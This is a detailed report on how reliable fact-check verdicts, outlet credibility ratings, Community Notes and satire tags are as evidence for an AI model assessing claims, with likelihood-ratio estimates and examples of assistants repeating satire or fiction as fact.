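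The explanation behind a middle rating, such as "half true", is much more useful than the rating. Some organisations, including Full Fact and Italy's Pagella Politica, publish verdicts of a sentence or more instead of a category. *Show Me the Work* (2025), an interview study with fact-checkers, notes that such verdicts can specify which parts of a claim are true. A model that retrieves one can accept the true parts and correct the rest. If it retrieves only the rating, it should open the article before telling the user anything about the claim.

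### Appeals

The closest thing to a correction rate for fact-checks comes from Meta, which reduced the distribution of posts that fact-checkers rated false and let the people who posted them complain. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network (2025) calculated from Meta's reports that in the last quarter of 2024, 3.25% of these complaints succeeded on Facebook (2,477 of 76,161) and 10.66% on Instagram (243 of 2,279). For posts that Meta had demoted as hate speech, 54% of complaints succeeded on Facebook and 81% on Instagram.

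The network, which represents fact-checkers and was arguing for the programme's survival, presents the low figures as a sign of accuracy. They may also reflect how hard it is to win an appeal against a fact-check. The figures leave out wrong labels that nobody complained about, and there may be many. In the second half of 2024, Meta's software attached fact-checkers' verdicts to more than 27 million pieces of Facebook content that it matched to already checked claims, and any mistaken match would have produced another wrong label.

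### Political bias in selection and in verdicts

Critics often accuse fact-checkers of political bias, which could affect which claims they check or what verdicts they reach. These two kinds of bias have different consequences for a model.

If an issuer checks twice as many claims from one party as from the other but makes errors at the same rate for both, its "false" label is equally strong evidence against a claim from either party. The bias matters when a claim has no label, because false claims from the less-checked party are more likely to go unchecked. Suppose instead that the issuer checks both parties equally and catches 90% of false claims from each, but labels 2% of the first party's true claims "false" and 6% of the second's. Its "false" label then has a likelihood ratio of 45 for the first party and 15 for the second, so a model should give less weight to its "false" labels on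 the second party's claims.

*Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* (Chuai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 35,014 statements that PolitiFact and Snopes checked between 2008 and 2023. False statements were 88.1% more likely than true ones to mention Democratic politicians and 26.5% less likely to mention Republicans. But the politicians mentioned did not necessarily make the statements. False statements that named politicians were also more likely to be pro-Republican, so many were probably attacks on Democrats, such as the claim that John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, had rigged the polls.

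The asymmetry has at least three possible explanations. More false claims about Democrats may circulate, fact-checkers may be quicker to check them, or fact-checkers may judge them more harshly. Chuai and colleagues could not separate these because they had only statements that the organisations had chosen to check, with the organisations' own verdicts. Even to answer the question in their title, which is about selection, they would have needed a sample of claims that nobody checked.

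There is less evidence on whether the verdicts are biased. Markowitz and colleagues took 100 of PolitiFact's checks of Trump and looked for other fact-checks of the same statements. Snopes had checked 8 and FactCheck.org 21, and neither contradicted PolitiFact on whether a statement was true. This is evidence against a strong bias at any one organisation, but not against a bias they all share. Altuncu and colleagues used a language model to detect political leaning in the text of the fact-checks in FACTors. More organisations appeared to lean left than right, though a fair number leaned right. The model judged only the writing, and a politically slanted article can still reach the correct verdict. A better test would have fact-checkers rate statements without knowing which party they came from or helped.

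Whether a claim gets checked also depends on how prominent the politician is. The Duke Reporters' Lab's review of the 2022 US elections found large gaps in fact-checking of politicians below the national level. An assistant that finds no fact-check of a state legislator's claim has therefore learned almost nothing about whether the claim is true.

### Outlet ratings

Services that rate whole websites broadly agree on which sites are better than others. In *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) compared six sets of ratings covering 11,520 domains. The sets included ratings from the companies NewsGuard (8,178 domains) and Ad Fontes Media (283), the website Media Bias/Fact Check (3,216), and eight professional fact-checkers (60). Correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86.

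Some of that agreement comes from shared sources. The Iffy index, one of the six, lists sites that Media Bias/Fact Check has rated as low-credibility, so it is not an independent assessment. Another set combines lists that various media and fact-checking organisations had already published.

Lin and colleagues also combined the ratings into a composite score between 0 and 1, which captures 68% of the variation in the underlying ratings. Reuters scores 1.00, the New York Times 0.86, Fox News 0.53, Breitbart 0.30 and Natural News 0.00. Since no service had rated every site, they used software to predict the missing ratings from the existing ratings. They produced several versions of the completed data and kept the one in which the ratings agreed most. The composite is probably sound for well-known sites, but for an obscure site it may be based on one real rating and predictions for the rest.

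Services that agree on how to rank sites can still score them on different scales. Lin and colleagues converted every rating to a scale from 0 to 1 and applied NewsGuard's usual cut-off of 0.60. By that standard, 80% of the sites rated by the fact-checkers were unreliable, compared with 29% of those rated by Ad Fontes. Scores for the same site can also differ greatly. Common Dreams, a left-wing news site, got 0.75 from Media Bias/Fact Check and 0.03 from the fact-checkers.

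The original scales don't all run in the same direction. According to *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*, a high NewsGuard score is good, while a score of 7 or more on Media Bias/Fact Check's ten-point scale for factual reporting means "low" or "very low". A pipeline that gives a model the line "credibility score: 8" also has to name the service and explain what the number means.

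Coverage is best for the English-language and Western press. *Consensus Credibility Scores*, from the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback, merges many lists and drew on the French weekly Courrier International for 365 European domains. The weekly describes its sources in prose, so Science Feedback had an analyst turn the descriptions into scores. A newspaper in Lagos or Jakarta is more likely to have no rating, which a model should not treat as evidence for or against its credibility. Lin and colleagues needed a number for every site, so they gave full marks on the Iffy index to any site the index did not list. One of these was What Does It Mean, which the fact-checkers had scored 0.00.

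Even an accurate outlet rating is only indirect evidence about any one sentence on the site, partly because it also measures editorial practices. NewsGuard's nine criteria, for instance, include whether a site corrects its errors and separates news from opinion. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that low-quality sites often republish articles from good ones, such as the Associated Press. Suppose 4% of factual sentences on well-rated sites are false and 20% on poorly rated ones. A model should then put the odds that a sentence is false about six times as high on a poorly rated site, even though four out of five sentences there are true.

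### What the studies can supply for Bayes' rule

Estimating the two rates in the likelihood ratio from agreement between fact-checkers requires strong assumptions. Suppose two fact-checkers give only "true" or "false" verdicts, make mistakes independently, and are wrong equally often about true and false claims. If they contradict each other once in 749 claims, as Snopes and PolitiFact did after Lee and colleagues' adjustments, each is wrong about 0.07% of the time, and a "false" label has a likelihood ratio of about 1,500. If they agree only 59.3% of the time, like the fact-checkers Renault and colleagues hired, each is wrong about 28% of the time, and the ratio is about 2.5. Both comparisons count shared mistakes as agreement.

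Markowitz and colleagues' data allow a more direct estimate, if we treat PolitiFact's verdicts as correct. The Post's database of false claims contained 77.4% of the Trump statements that PolitiFact had rated "half true" or worse, but only 1 of the 64 (1.6%) that it had rated "true" or "mostly true". The likelihood ratio is therefore about 50. But the 1.6% rests on a single statement, and three more like it would have cut the ratio to 12. Markowitz and colleagues also searched for the true statements by exact wording only, so they may have missed some. The figures also cover only one politician, and the Post was trying to catalogue all of his false statements.

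An assistant also has to find the label. Yang, Christensen and colleagues (2024), in *Are Fact-Checking Tools Reliable?*, entered 1,000 false claims about COVID-19 into Google's fact-check search. Fact-checkers had already debunked all of them, yet 84.2% of the searches returned nothing. Of the relevant results returned, 91.5% had a verdict of false or partly false. This gives a rough figure for how often the tool finds a label for a false claim. The study tested no true claims, so there is no matching figure for them.

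The main gap in this research is its shortage of true claims. In Lee and colleagues' data, only 11% of PolitiFact's articles and 29% of Snopes's had a verdict of "true" or "mostly true". By contrast, Wack and Warren found that among the posts X users asked about that Grok rated either true or false, it rated about half true. To measure how often true claims get a "false" label, researchers would need a large sample of claims that later records settled, such as official counts or court findings, and would have to look up what fact-checkers had published before those records appeared. Until then, a ratio in the tens seems a defensible starting point for a plain "false" from an established fact-checker on the exact claim in question, and a ratio close to 1 for "half true".

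## How accurate Community Notes are and what a missing note means

Volunteers write Community Notes, and software selects which ones the public sees. A language model has to weigh a note as evidence and also interpret the absence of one, which is far more common. Nearly all the research is about X, because X publishes its notes, ratings and scoring code, while Meta's version of the algorithm is closed.

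### How a note reaches a post

To write a note on X, a contributor classifies a post as "potentially misleading" or "not misleading" and gives a short explanation, usually with links. Wack and Warren describe the first kind of note as flagging the post and the second as verifying it. Other contributors then rate the note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". According to X's help page, the public sees a note only if contributors with different points of view find it helpful. Meta's platforms have the same requirement.

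The software recalculates its scores every hour, as Laprevotte explains in *Needs More Ratings* (2026). When a note passes, X waits a short time before showing it beneath the post. The note can still lose or regain its place until two weeks after it was written, when X locks its status. An assistant that reads a stored copy of the page may therefore see a note that X has since removed.

Only notes that flag a problem with a post can appear publicly. Wack and Warren read X's scoring code from August 2026 and found that both rules for promoting a note to public display skip notes that verify a post, however highly contributors rate them. X's documentation describes a plan to change this.

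### The scoring model

Under a simple vote, the larger political camp could decide which notes appear. An early version of the system, then called Birdwatch, required 84% of ratings to be "helpful". Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, the platform team's own account, replaced the vote with a model that predicts each rating from who gave it:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

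A "helpful" rating counts as 1 and a "not helpful" rating as 0. The overall mean, μ, is how generous raters are in general, and the rater term, i_u, is how generous this rater is. The rater and the note each have a viewpoint, f_u and f_n, and the product of the two is positive when they match. The software infers these viewpoints from which people tend to rate the same notes alike. The note term, i_n, is the approval left over after the model accounts for the other terms.

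The software fits the model by choosing values that predict the actual ratings well, with a penalty for large values. The penalty is five times higher on the note term than on the viewpoints (0.15 against 0.03), so the software attributes approval to a shared viewpoint where it can. A note gets a high note term only if people with different viewpoints liked it.

In the 2022 version, a note was rated helpful if its term was at least 0.40 and not helpful if it was −0.08 or below. Notes in between were marked "needs more ratings". Laprevotte gives the same formula, penalties and 0.40 threshold for 2026, with further conditions, including that the note's viewpoint value must be between −0.5 and 0.5.

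Suppose μ plus the rater term is 0.2 for every rater, and raters in camp A have a viewpoint of +1 and those in camp B −1. A "helpful" rating is then 0.8 above this baseline and a "not helpful" rating 0.2 below it. Laprevotte calculates that the penalty on the note term has the same effect as about nine extra ratings pulling it towards zero. The weaker penalty on the note's viewpoint then has the effect of about 1.8 extra ratings. If the raters' values stay fixed, the best-fitting values for five notes are as follows.

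| Ratings the note receives | Note term | Note's viewpoint | Passes both thresholds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 "helpful" from camp A | 0.13 | 0.64 | No |
| 20 "helpful" from A, 20 "not helpful" from B | 0.25 | 0.48 | No |
| 20 "helpful" from each camp | 0.65 | 0 | Yes |
| 5 "helpful" from each camp | 0.42 | 0 | Yes |
| 4 "helpful" from each camp | 0.38 | 0 | No |

The note that only camp A rated has 40 "helpful" ratings and no negative ones, but the software attributes most of that approval to viewpoint. More "helpful" ratings from camp A could never raise its note term above about 0.13. If the same 40 ratings come equally from both camps, viewpoint can't explain them and the note passes easily.

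The last row fails only because eight ratings are too few, which is a common problem on X. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that met every other condition but had too low a note term. A third of them had good enough ratings on average and needed only more ratings like those. Many will never get them, since 44.3% of the older notes in this group received no further ratings that counted after their first day. X has tried to publish notes faster. A public comment to the Oversight Board (2025) links a new scoring pilot in November 2025 to criticism that notes appear too slowly, and Laprevotte mentions a second scoring model, in use since late 2025, that can publish notes with fewer ratings.

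The score measures whether people who usually disagree both find a note helpful, not whether it is true. Wojcik and colleagues acknowledge that large groups may rate a misleading note as helpful because it fits what they already believe. The formula does not correct for a misconception that both camps share. The 2022 version dropped raters whose early ratings matched the provisional outcome less than 66% of the time. That removes careless raters, but it would also remove someone who was often right when the consensus was wrong.

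### How accurate displayed notes are

In a survey of Twitter users by Wojcik and colleagues, people who saw a note the algorithm had selected were about 26% less likely to agree with the misleading tweet's claim than people who saw only the tweet. This shows that the notes persuade people, but a well-written false note might too.

The best direct evidence on accuracy comes from a study of COVID-19 vaccine notes in the medical journal JAMA. According to UC San Diego's *Study Finds X's (Formerly Twitter's) Community Notes Provide Accurate, Credible Answers*, the researchers started with 45,783 notes from the year to December 2023 and found 657 about COVID-19 vaccination. The 45,783 were probably notes that X had displayed, because contributors wrote more than 360,000 notes in 2023, by Wack and Warren's counts. CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible,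 researchers say* reports that the researchers took a random sample of 205 of the 657. Their reviewers, who included an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist, judged 97.5% of the sampled notes entirely accurate, 2% partly accurate and 0.5% inaccurate. They initially agreed on accuracy for 96% of the notes and then resolved the rest.

The 0.5% is one note in a sample of 205, so the true share of inaccurate notes could plausibly be as high as 3%, which is still low. But one of the researchers said that the notes typically addressed obvious misinformation, and there is an unusually large scientific literature on vaccine claims. Notes about a breaking news story or a politician's motives may be less accurate. The study also judged only the notes, not the posts, and an accurate note can appear under an accurate post if it only adds context.

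Pilarski, Solovev and Pröllochs (2023), in *Community Notes vs. Snoping*, compared notes with professional fact-checkers' verdicts. They used notes from the pilot phase, January 2021 to October 2022, and looked for tweets to which someone had also replied with a link to a Snopes, PolitiFact or Truth or Fiction article. Only 581 tweets, 0.9% of the total, had both a note and such a reply. The majority verdict of the notes matched the fact-checkers' verdict on 80.2% of these tweets.

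Almost all of that agreement was about misleading tweets. Pilarski and colleagues report that 117 of the 581 tweets had a majority verdict of "not misleading" from one group or the other, which leaves 464 that both groups called misleading. The 80.2% agreement rate corresponds to 466 tweets, so the groups can have agreed on a "not misleading" verdict for only about two. The study is therefore evidence that contributors and professionals recognise many of the same falsehoods, but almost no evidence that contributors avoid flagging true posts.

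Some of the disagreement probably came from errors in matching articles to tweets. Software decided whether the linked article concerned the tweet's claim, and two research assistants who checked its choices found 81.4% of the pairs at least somewhat related. The comparison also included notes that the public never saw, which are probably less accurate than displayed ones.

### Notes that rest on fact-checks

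If a model finds both a note and a professional fact-check, they may not be separate evidence, because some notes cite fact-checks. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2025) examined 664,000 English notes that addressed misinformation, drawn from all 1.5 million notes written up to January 2025. At least 5% linked to a professional fact-check. The share was 7% among notes rated helpful and 1% among notes rated not helpful. An earlier study put the overall share at 1.2%, possibly because it used a shorter list of fact-checkers and counted newspapers' fact-checking desks as ordinary news.

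Borenstein and colleagues conclude that successful notes rely heavily on professional fact-checking. The figures support this for some subjects, since notes on posts tied to a broader narrative or conspiracy theory were twice as likely to cite fact-checkers. But 93% of helpful notes did not link to a fact-checker, and many notes appear too early to have copied a fact-check. Laprevotte reports that displayed notes take 26 hours to appear on average, and cites a study of the 2022 US midterms in which the median fact-check came four days after a false story first appeared.

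The 7% figure also doesn't apply when a model already has both a note and a fact-check. Most notes concern posts that no professional checked, so their writers had no fact-check to link to. When one exists, the share of notes that depend on it is probably much higher, and some writers will have read it but cited its sources instead. A model can at least check the links. A note that links to AFP's article adds little to AFP's verdict, but one that links to a court record AFP didn't use adds new evidence.

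### What a missing note means

Wack and Warren's figures can be used to estimate how much a note, or the lack of one, should change a model's belief. They collected 29,294 posts from January and February 2026 under which users had asked Grok, X's AI assistant, whether the post was true. They looked up each post in the October 2026 Community Notes data, which gave every post at least seven months to attract a note. Contributors had written a note on 15.6% of the posts, and a note was displayed on 3.3% of the posts.

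Grok classified 9,257 of these posts as false and 9,785 as true. A note appeared on 7.0% of the posts Grok classified as false and on 1.6% of those it classified as true. The likelihood ratio for a displayed note is therefore 7.0/1.6, or about 4.4, which would raise a model's estimate of the probability that a post is false from 50% to 81%. The ratio for no displayed note is 93.0/98.4, or about 0.95, which would lower that estimate from 50% to 49%.

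A missing note is weak evidence that a post is true because most false posts have none. Even if notes on true posts stayed as rare as they are now, about half of all false posts would need to carry notes before a missing note halved the odds that a post was false.

A missing note is even weaker evidence at the time a user asks about a post. Of the 968 posts that eventually displayed a note, only 55 had one before the first question to Grok. The median note appeared 7.3 hours after that question. If the delay was similar for true and false posts, the ratio for a missing note at the time of the question was about 0.997.

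Popular posts get notes more often, but not often enough to make a missing note much more informative. X displayed a note on 6.2% of the most-liked fifth of the posts and on 0.1% of the least-liked fifth. A missing note is most informative on posts prominent enough that professional fact-checkers checked them too. Even for posts that AFP had fact-checked, Mantzarlis's figures imply a ratio for a missing note of at least about 0.8 on X and 0.97 on Instagram.

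Organised propaganda can also outpace the notes. CheckFirst's *“Pravda” Network* describes several hundred sites that pass on Russian news and Telegram content. CheckFirst found 153 notes in three years that referred to the network's sites, but it collected 2,018 tweets promoting just one of those sites in three months.

A post can lack a note for many reasons. Nobody may have written one, or too few people may have rated the one that was written. The raters may have disagreed along political lines or agreed that the note was bad. Contributors may even have confirmed that the post was accurate, in a note that X doesn't show. A missing note therefore doesn't amount to approval of the post.

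People tend to take a missing warning as a sign of accuracy. Wack and Warren cite an experiment in which putting warnings on some false headlines made people think the headlines without warnings were more accurate. An assistant could cause the same error by telling a user that a post "has no Community Note" without adding that most false posts don't have one either.

The same reasoning applies to missing fact-checks. Google's fact-check search returned no results so often in Yang and colleagues' test that the ratio for an empty result can't be below 0.84, even for claims that professionals have debunked. For false claims in general, the ratio must be closer to 1.

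### Why the ratio for a displayed note is uncertain

The 4.4 figure depends on Grok's verdicts, and Grok makes mistakes. Wack and Warren had Perplexity, another AI system that searches the web, judge a sample of the posts. When Perplexity could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. Grok's errors put some true posts in the false group and some false posts in the true group, which makes the two groups look more alike than they are.

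The effect can be large. If Perplexity were always right, and the chance of a displayed note depended only on whether the post was true, the observed 7.0% and 1.6% would mean that about 8.7% of false posts and 0.3% of true ones had notes. The ratio for a displayed note would then be about 33 instead of 4.4, while that for a missing note would only fall from 0.95 to 0.92.

Perplexity isn't always right, and there are also reasons why 4.4 could be too high. Grok typically answers within a minute, in public, directly beneath the question. Contributors who write or rate a note hours later may have read the answer. If so, the note and Grok would agree more often than two independent judges would. Nobody has measured how often this happens.

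Notes that only add context also distort the ratio. Wack and Warren had a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, classify the 171 displayed notes on posts that Grok had judged true. Of these notes, 57.3% contradicted the post's central claim, so either Grok or the note was wrong. Another 37.4% objected to something else without disputing the central claim.

| What the displayed note objected to | Share of the 171 notes |
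|---|---|
| The central claim is false | 57.3% |
| The facts stand, but the framing or implication is misleading | 20.5% |
| Context is missing | 6.4% |
| The claim was accurate when made but is now out of date | 5.8% |
| A minor detail is wrong | 4.7% |
| Other, or not classified | 5.3% |

Of the 152 posts that Grok judged true and that carried a note, 58 had notes that didn't dispute the central claim. One of those notes said that "the core story is true" and corrected two details. Without those 58 posts, the share of true posts with a note drops from 1.6% to about 1.0%, and the ratio rises to about 7. But Wack and Warren didn't classify the notes on posts that Grok judged false. Some of those notes surely added only context as well, so 7 is probably too high for a note that disputes the central claim. Wack and Warren also had no human check their classification.

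Grok gave a clear verdict on about 800 of the posts with a displayed note, and the 98 notes discussed above contradicted both the post and Grok. If Grok was right about every post it called true, up to 12% of the 800 posts carried a mistaken note. That estimate is pessimistic, because the vaccine study's 0.5% suggests that Grok was probably wrong in many of these cases, though the difference in subject matter could explain some of the gap.

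The ratio also seems to vary by topic. It is about 6 for war and geopolitics and 2.5 for health and medicine, but only about 34 health posts had a displayed note, so the health figure could easily be off by a factor of two.

This evidence is consistent with a ratio between 5 and 30 for a note that plainly disputes the claim a user asked about. That is weaker than, or at best similar to, a plain "false" from an established fact-checker. There is no good estimate for a note that adds context. The model should use such a note to interpret the post, but should not count the note itself as evidence against the post.

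### Proposed notes that X does not show

X publishes every note, including the ones it never displays, so a developer could give a model the undisplayed notes too. This is tempting because most notes are never displayed. According to Laprevotte, X displays 9% of notes, and Meta has reported 6% for its own system.

Wack and Warren's figures also give a rough estimate of how informative unshown notes are. Contributors wrote a flagging note on 25.4% of the posts Grok classified as false and 10.0% of those it classified as true. Excluding the posts where one of these notes was displayed leaves 18.4% and 8.5%.

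| What a pipeline finds for the post | Grok judged false | Grok judged true | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed note | 7.0% | 1.6% | 4.4 |
| Flagging note proposed, none displayed | 18.4% | 8.5% | 2.2 |
| No flagging note proposed | 74.6% | 90.0% | 0.83 |
| Verifying note proposed | 6.6% | 5.0% | 1.3 |

A note that flags a post but isn't shown is weak evidence that the post is false. Its likelihood ratio of 2.2 would raise a 50% belief that the post is false to 69%. Presenting such a note to users as a Community Note would be risky for an assistant, because raters may have seen the note and rejected it. Pilarski and colleagues found that when a tweet had several notes during the pilot phase, an average of 17% of them disagreed with the majority.

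Contributors wrote verifying notes slightly more often on posts that Grok judged false, so a verifying note is, if anything, weak evidence against the post. This is possibly because people write them to defend a post that a flagging note has already criticized. On these posts, 60.6% of contributors' ratings of verifying notes were "helpful", compared with 50.0% for flagging notes. But the "helpful" ratings may come mostly from the post's supporters, a bias that the viewpoint terms are meant to correct. If X starts to display verifying notes that pass the usual test, the ratio for those notes could be quite different.

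### Coordinated rating

A group that wants to remove a note can tell its members to rate it "not helpful". Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes, Tow Center speaks to contributors* describes how the account Shadow of Ezra posted that Jacqueline Kennedy sought methamphetamine under the guise of vitamin B shots. A note refuting this was rated helpful about three hours after someone proposed it. Shadow of Ezra then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note not helpful, and after about a day the note lost its helpful status. The Tow Center found at least twenty other cases in which this channel or another urged subscribers to rate notes.

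The scoring model makes it plausible that the subscribers caused the change, though the timing doesn't prove it. In the worked example, a note with five "helpful" ratings from each camp has a note term of 0.42. One "not helpful" rating from camp B lowers it to 0.39, below the threshold. Laprevotte cites simulations in which 5–20% of raters, acting together, could suppress helpful notes they targeted. An honest rater can have the same effect by accident, since Laprevotte shows that an extra "helpful" rating from someone who calls most notes helpful can push a borderline note back under the threshold.

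Getting a false note displayed is harder, because raters from both camps must approve it. A group can do this by building up accounts whose rating history puts them in the opposing camp, then having all its accounts approve the same note. Laprevotte cites research showing that accounts can manipulate the algorithm this way.

Adding false notes would mislead a model much more than suppressing real ones. Suppression removes labels from false posts, which gives the model less help, but a missing note was already almost useless as evidence. False notes add labels to true posts. Only about 1.6% of true posts have notes, so even a few false ones would greatly reduce the ratio, as in the forgery calculation for fact-checks. A model should therefore be more careful with a displayed note on a subject where organised groups have a reason to fake agreement.

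### Notes and verdicts written by AI

Since July 2025, X has allowed people to submit notes using their own AI pipelines. Human contributors rate these notes like any others. By Wack and Warren's count, contributors wrote about 757,000 flagging notes in the first nine months of 2026, compared with 658,000 in all of 2025. AI writers probably account for part of the increase, but the counts don't separate them from people. The average number of ratings per flagging note fell from 84 to 50, although newer notes have also had less time to collect ratings.

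Raters from both camps have approved any AI-written note that passes. This is real evidence, but they rated how helpful the note was and may not have opened its links. If the model that wrote the note misread a source, an assistant that uses the same model or a similar one is likely to accept the mistake when it retrieves the note. It would then treat an error it could have made itself as confirmed by the public.

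Grok's replies are also AI-written labels. In Wack and Warren's sample, Grok gave about thirty answers for every post with a displayed note, so an assistant that retrieves a disputed thread from X is more likely to find Grok's opinion in it than a Community Note. With Perplexity's judgements as the standard, a "false" from Grok has a likelihood ratio of about 4.5. That is probably too high, because two AI systems that search the same web will share some mistakes, and Grok-3 agreed much less often with professional fact-checkers. Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Most of the others referred vaguely to reports or searches.

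These labels can also influence each other. Suppose Grok finds a mistaken news article and calls a true post false. An AI pipeline finds the same article and drafts a note, and contributors who have read Grok's reply rate the note helpful. An assistant that retrieves the thread the next day sees a verdict, a note and the approval of both camps that all depend on one article. If it multiplied a likelihood ratio of 4.5 for Grok by 4.4 for the note, its confidence that the post was false would rise from 50% to 95%. It can avoid this by opening the links in the note and in Grok's answer, and treating labels that cite the same article as one piece of evidence.

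## Satire tags and labels lost or reversed before the model reads them

A satire tag indicates how to read a text, but it doesn't identify which sentences are false. In *Cape Breton to create new, more annoying time zone*, published in 2024 by the Canadian parody site The Beaverton, the residents of Cape Breton island announce their own time zone between Atlantic time and Newfoundland time. The island and both existing time zones are real. A satire tag on the page is a warning not to believe in the new zone, not a reason to doubt the existing ones. A "false" verdict on the whole article would be wrong about several of its sentences.

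Satirists invent events freely, so a model that knows a text is satire should treat it as weak evidence for what it describes. But satirists also joke about real events. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and 22 public broadcasters, reports that when Google's Gemini was asked "Did Elon Musk do a Nazi salute?", it relied on a satirical Radio France segment and repeated the segment's lewd joke about Musk's arm. Musk did make the gesture, though people disagreed about what he meant by it. Gemini was wrong to use the segment as a source, but a satire tag would have been no reason to doubt that the gesture took place.

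An assistant that retrieves a tagged page should therefore look elsewhere for the facts and still answer questions about the page. The Beaverton piece is irrelevant if a user asks what time it is in Cape Breton, but a user who asks whether the island is getting a new time zone should be told that it isn't and that the idea comes from a joke. The assistant should also be able to explain the joke. *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation* (Gupta, Liu and Joshi, 2026) borrows a distinction from literary criticism between the narrator, who reports the events seriously, and the implied author, who means something else. In one of the paper's examples, the narrator reports that a woman has paused her scrolling to announce that she will read 20 books this year, while the implied author thinks she will go on scrolling.

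### How a joke loses its tag

The best-known failure, now mostly of historical interest, came in May 2024, when Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of its search results, repeated advice from the satirical site The Onion to eat rocks. Google explained in *AI Overviews*, its account of the episode, that a geological software provider had republished the satire on its own website. Hardly anyone had searched for how many rocks to eat, and few serious pages discussed it, so the copy was one of the only results. Google made more than a dozen changes, including limiting satire, humour and user-generated content in the overviews and improving its detection of nonsensical queries. A filter that only recognised satirical websites would still have missed this copy, because it was on a site about geology.

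A Welsh case from 2025 shows how little an author can do about copies of a satirical story. Ben Black, who runs the community news site Cwmbran Life, used to publish an invented story every April Fools' Day. In 2020 he wrote that Guinness World Records had recognised Cwmbran for having the most roundabouts per square kilometre. According to the BBC's *Google AI presented my April Fools' story as real news*, he marked the story as a prank that afternoon, but the next day he found that a larger national news site had copied it, and he couldn't get the copy removed. Five years later, he searched for his old stories and found a Google AI Overview presenting the record as real.

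The overview probably drew on an untagged copy, but the BBC's report doesn't identify which one. The report's screenshot shows an article by LearnDrive, a website for learner drivers, directly below the overview, and Black said that both Google's tool and a learner-driver site had used his story. Silicon UK's *Google AI Presents April Fool's Joke As True* found that Yahoo News UK still carried a 2020 version as real news, so that copy is another possible source. Silicon UK also gives a different date for the correction, after Black had discovered the overview. If that date were right, his own page would also have been untagged when Google read it. The BBC interviewed Black, so its date is more likely to be correct.

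The copies of the story, like copied labels, add no evidence to one another. Checking with Guinness World Records, the story's named source, would have been useful.

Screenshots remove tags more thoroughly than copied text does. The X account @SatireSquadHQ posts invented headlines under the logo of CBC, Canada's public broadcaster. The account explains in its profile that posts with a red square emoji are satire. A fact-check carried by CJME traced one headline, about the United States reclassifying Canada as high risk, to a thread that contained the red square. But people shared a screenshot of the article on X, Threads and TikTok, where viewers could see the CBC logo and had no reason to visit the profile. An assistant that retrieved the original post with its emoji would still need the profile to interpret the red square.

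Satire is most misleading when a reputable publication repeats it as fact. YourKenora.ca's *Canadian satire writer fools Time Magazine with made up quote* reports that Time printed a quotation that The Beaverton had invented for Pete Hoekstra, the US ambassador to Canada. A model that retrieved the Time article would find no satire tag, and Time would probably have a good outlet rating, which would make the quotation more believable.

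### When the original is the source

AI systems also repeat satire directly from satirical sites. In June 2025, a year after Google's changes, the writer behind The Beaverton's Cape Breton piece found both Google's AI and Meta AI citing it. Daily Hive's *Google and Meta AI cite satirical article about Canadian time zones* (2025) quotes Google's answer, which put the new zone 12 minutes ahead of mainland Nova Scotia and 18 minutes behind Newfoundland. The numbers are plausible because they add up to the real half-hour difference. The Beaverton article's headline and opening don't mention satire, and it starts with a place name in capitals, as a news agency report would, so a reader has to know that The Beaverton is a satirical site. When Daily Hive tried the search two days after the writer posted about it, the AI answer had disappeared.

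The SCP Foundation is a collaborative horror-fiction project whose writers describe imaginary creatures and objects in the form of official records. In June 2026, Harrison Dupré's Futurism article *Google's AI Overviews Feature Is Telling Users That SCP Horror Fiction Entities Are Real* reported at least 20 AI Overviews that presented SCP entries as fact. One described SCP-565, a human head that crawls along the seafloor, and added that DNA and dental records had identified its owner. Another described SCP-426, a toaster that makes everyone who mentions it speak as if they were the toaster, and began "Hello, I am SCP-426".

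The SCP Foundation prominently states that its entries are fiction, but the model won't see that disclaimer if it is on another page and the pipeline retrieves only the entry. The model had very likely learned about such a well-known project in training, though, so a lost label is at most part of the explanation. The wording of the question may also have contributed. Someone who searches for "SCP-565" is usually a fan who wants the plot, and people often describe fiction without repeating that it is fiction. A few overviews did mention the "lore" or the SCP "universe". But Harrison Dupré points out that some searchers may be children trying to find out whether the monsters exist. Adding "in the SCP horror stories" would have served both groups.

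The failure was also inconsistent. WinBuzzer's *Google AI Overviews State Some Fiction-Content as Facts* (2026) reports that later checks couldn't reproduce the SCP-565 overview and that Google's separate AI Mode described the creature as fictional.

Reputable outlets also publish satire, and a rating of the outlet can't identify which items are jokes. In the EBU study, Perplexity used a satirical column to answer Radio France's question about why people hate Tesla. The answer stated that arriving at a left-wing family dinner in a Tesla could provoke hostility, without indicating that this was a humorist's view. The broadcasters had asked the assistants to use their own material where possible, which made their satire more likely to turn up. The answers came from free versions of the assistants in May and June 2025. They are examples, so they don't establish how often this happens.

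Checking an answer against its cited source won't catch these errors. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*, reports an analysis in which the cited source did not support one in nine claims in AI Overviews. The Cape Breton answer would have passed that check because the article it cited does describe a new time zone.

### How a snippet reverses a fact-check

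A fact-checker has to state a claim before rejecting it, so every fact-check contains a passage that reads like an endorsement on its own. Search engines choose snippets partly by how well they match the query. When someone searches for a false claim in its usual wording, the best match may be the sentence that quotes it.

Full Fact's *Google Search is vandalising the internet. Here’s how* (2025) surveys how the charity's recent fact-checks appeared in Google's results. In 10–15% of searches, Google displayed text suggesting that Full Fact had reached the opposite conclusion. Slightly different wordings of the same claim produced snippets from different parts of the page, ranging from correct to actively misleading.

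Full Fact's main example went wrong in another way. The organiser of a London rally in September 2025 had said that police put the attendance at three million, but the charity found that the police estimate was 110,000 to 150,000. For the search "crowd march size", Google took a passage from deep within the article, which made it look as if the march had been about the Iraq war and had drawn over a million people. The passage didn't repeat the false claim, but it would have left readers with a number several times too high.

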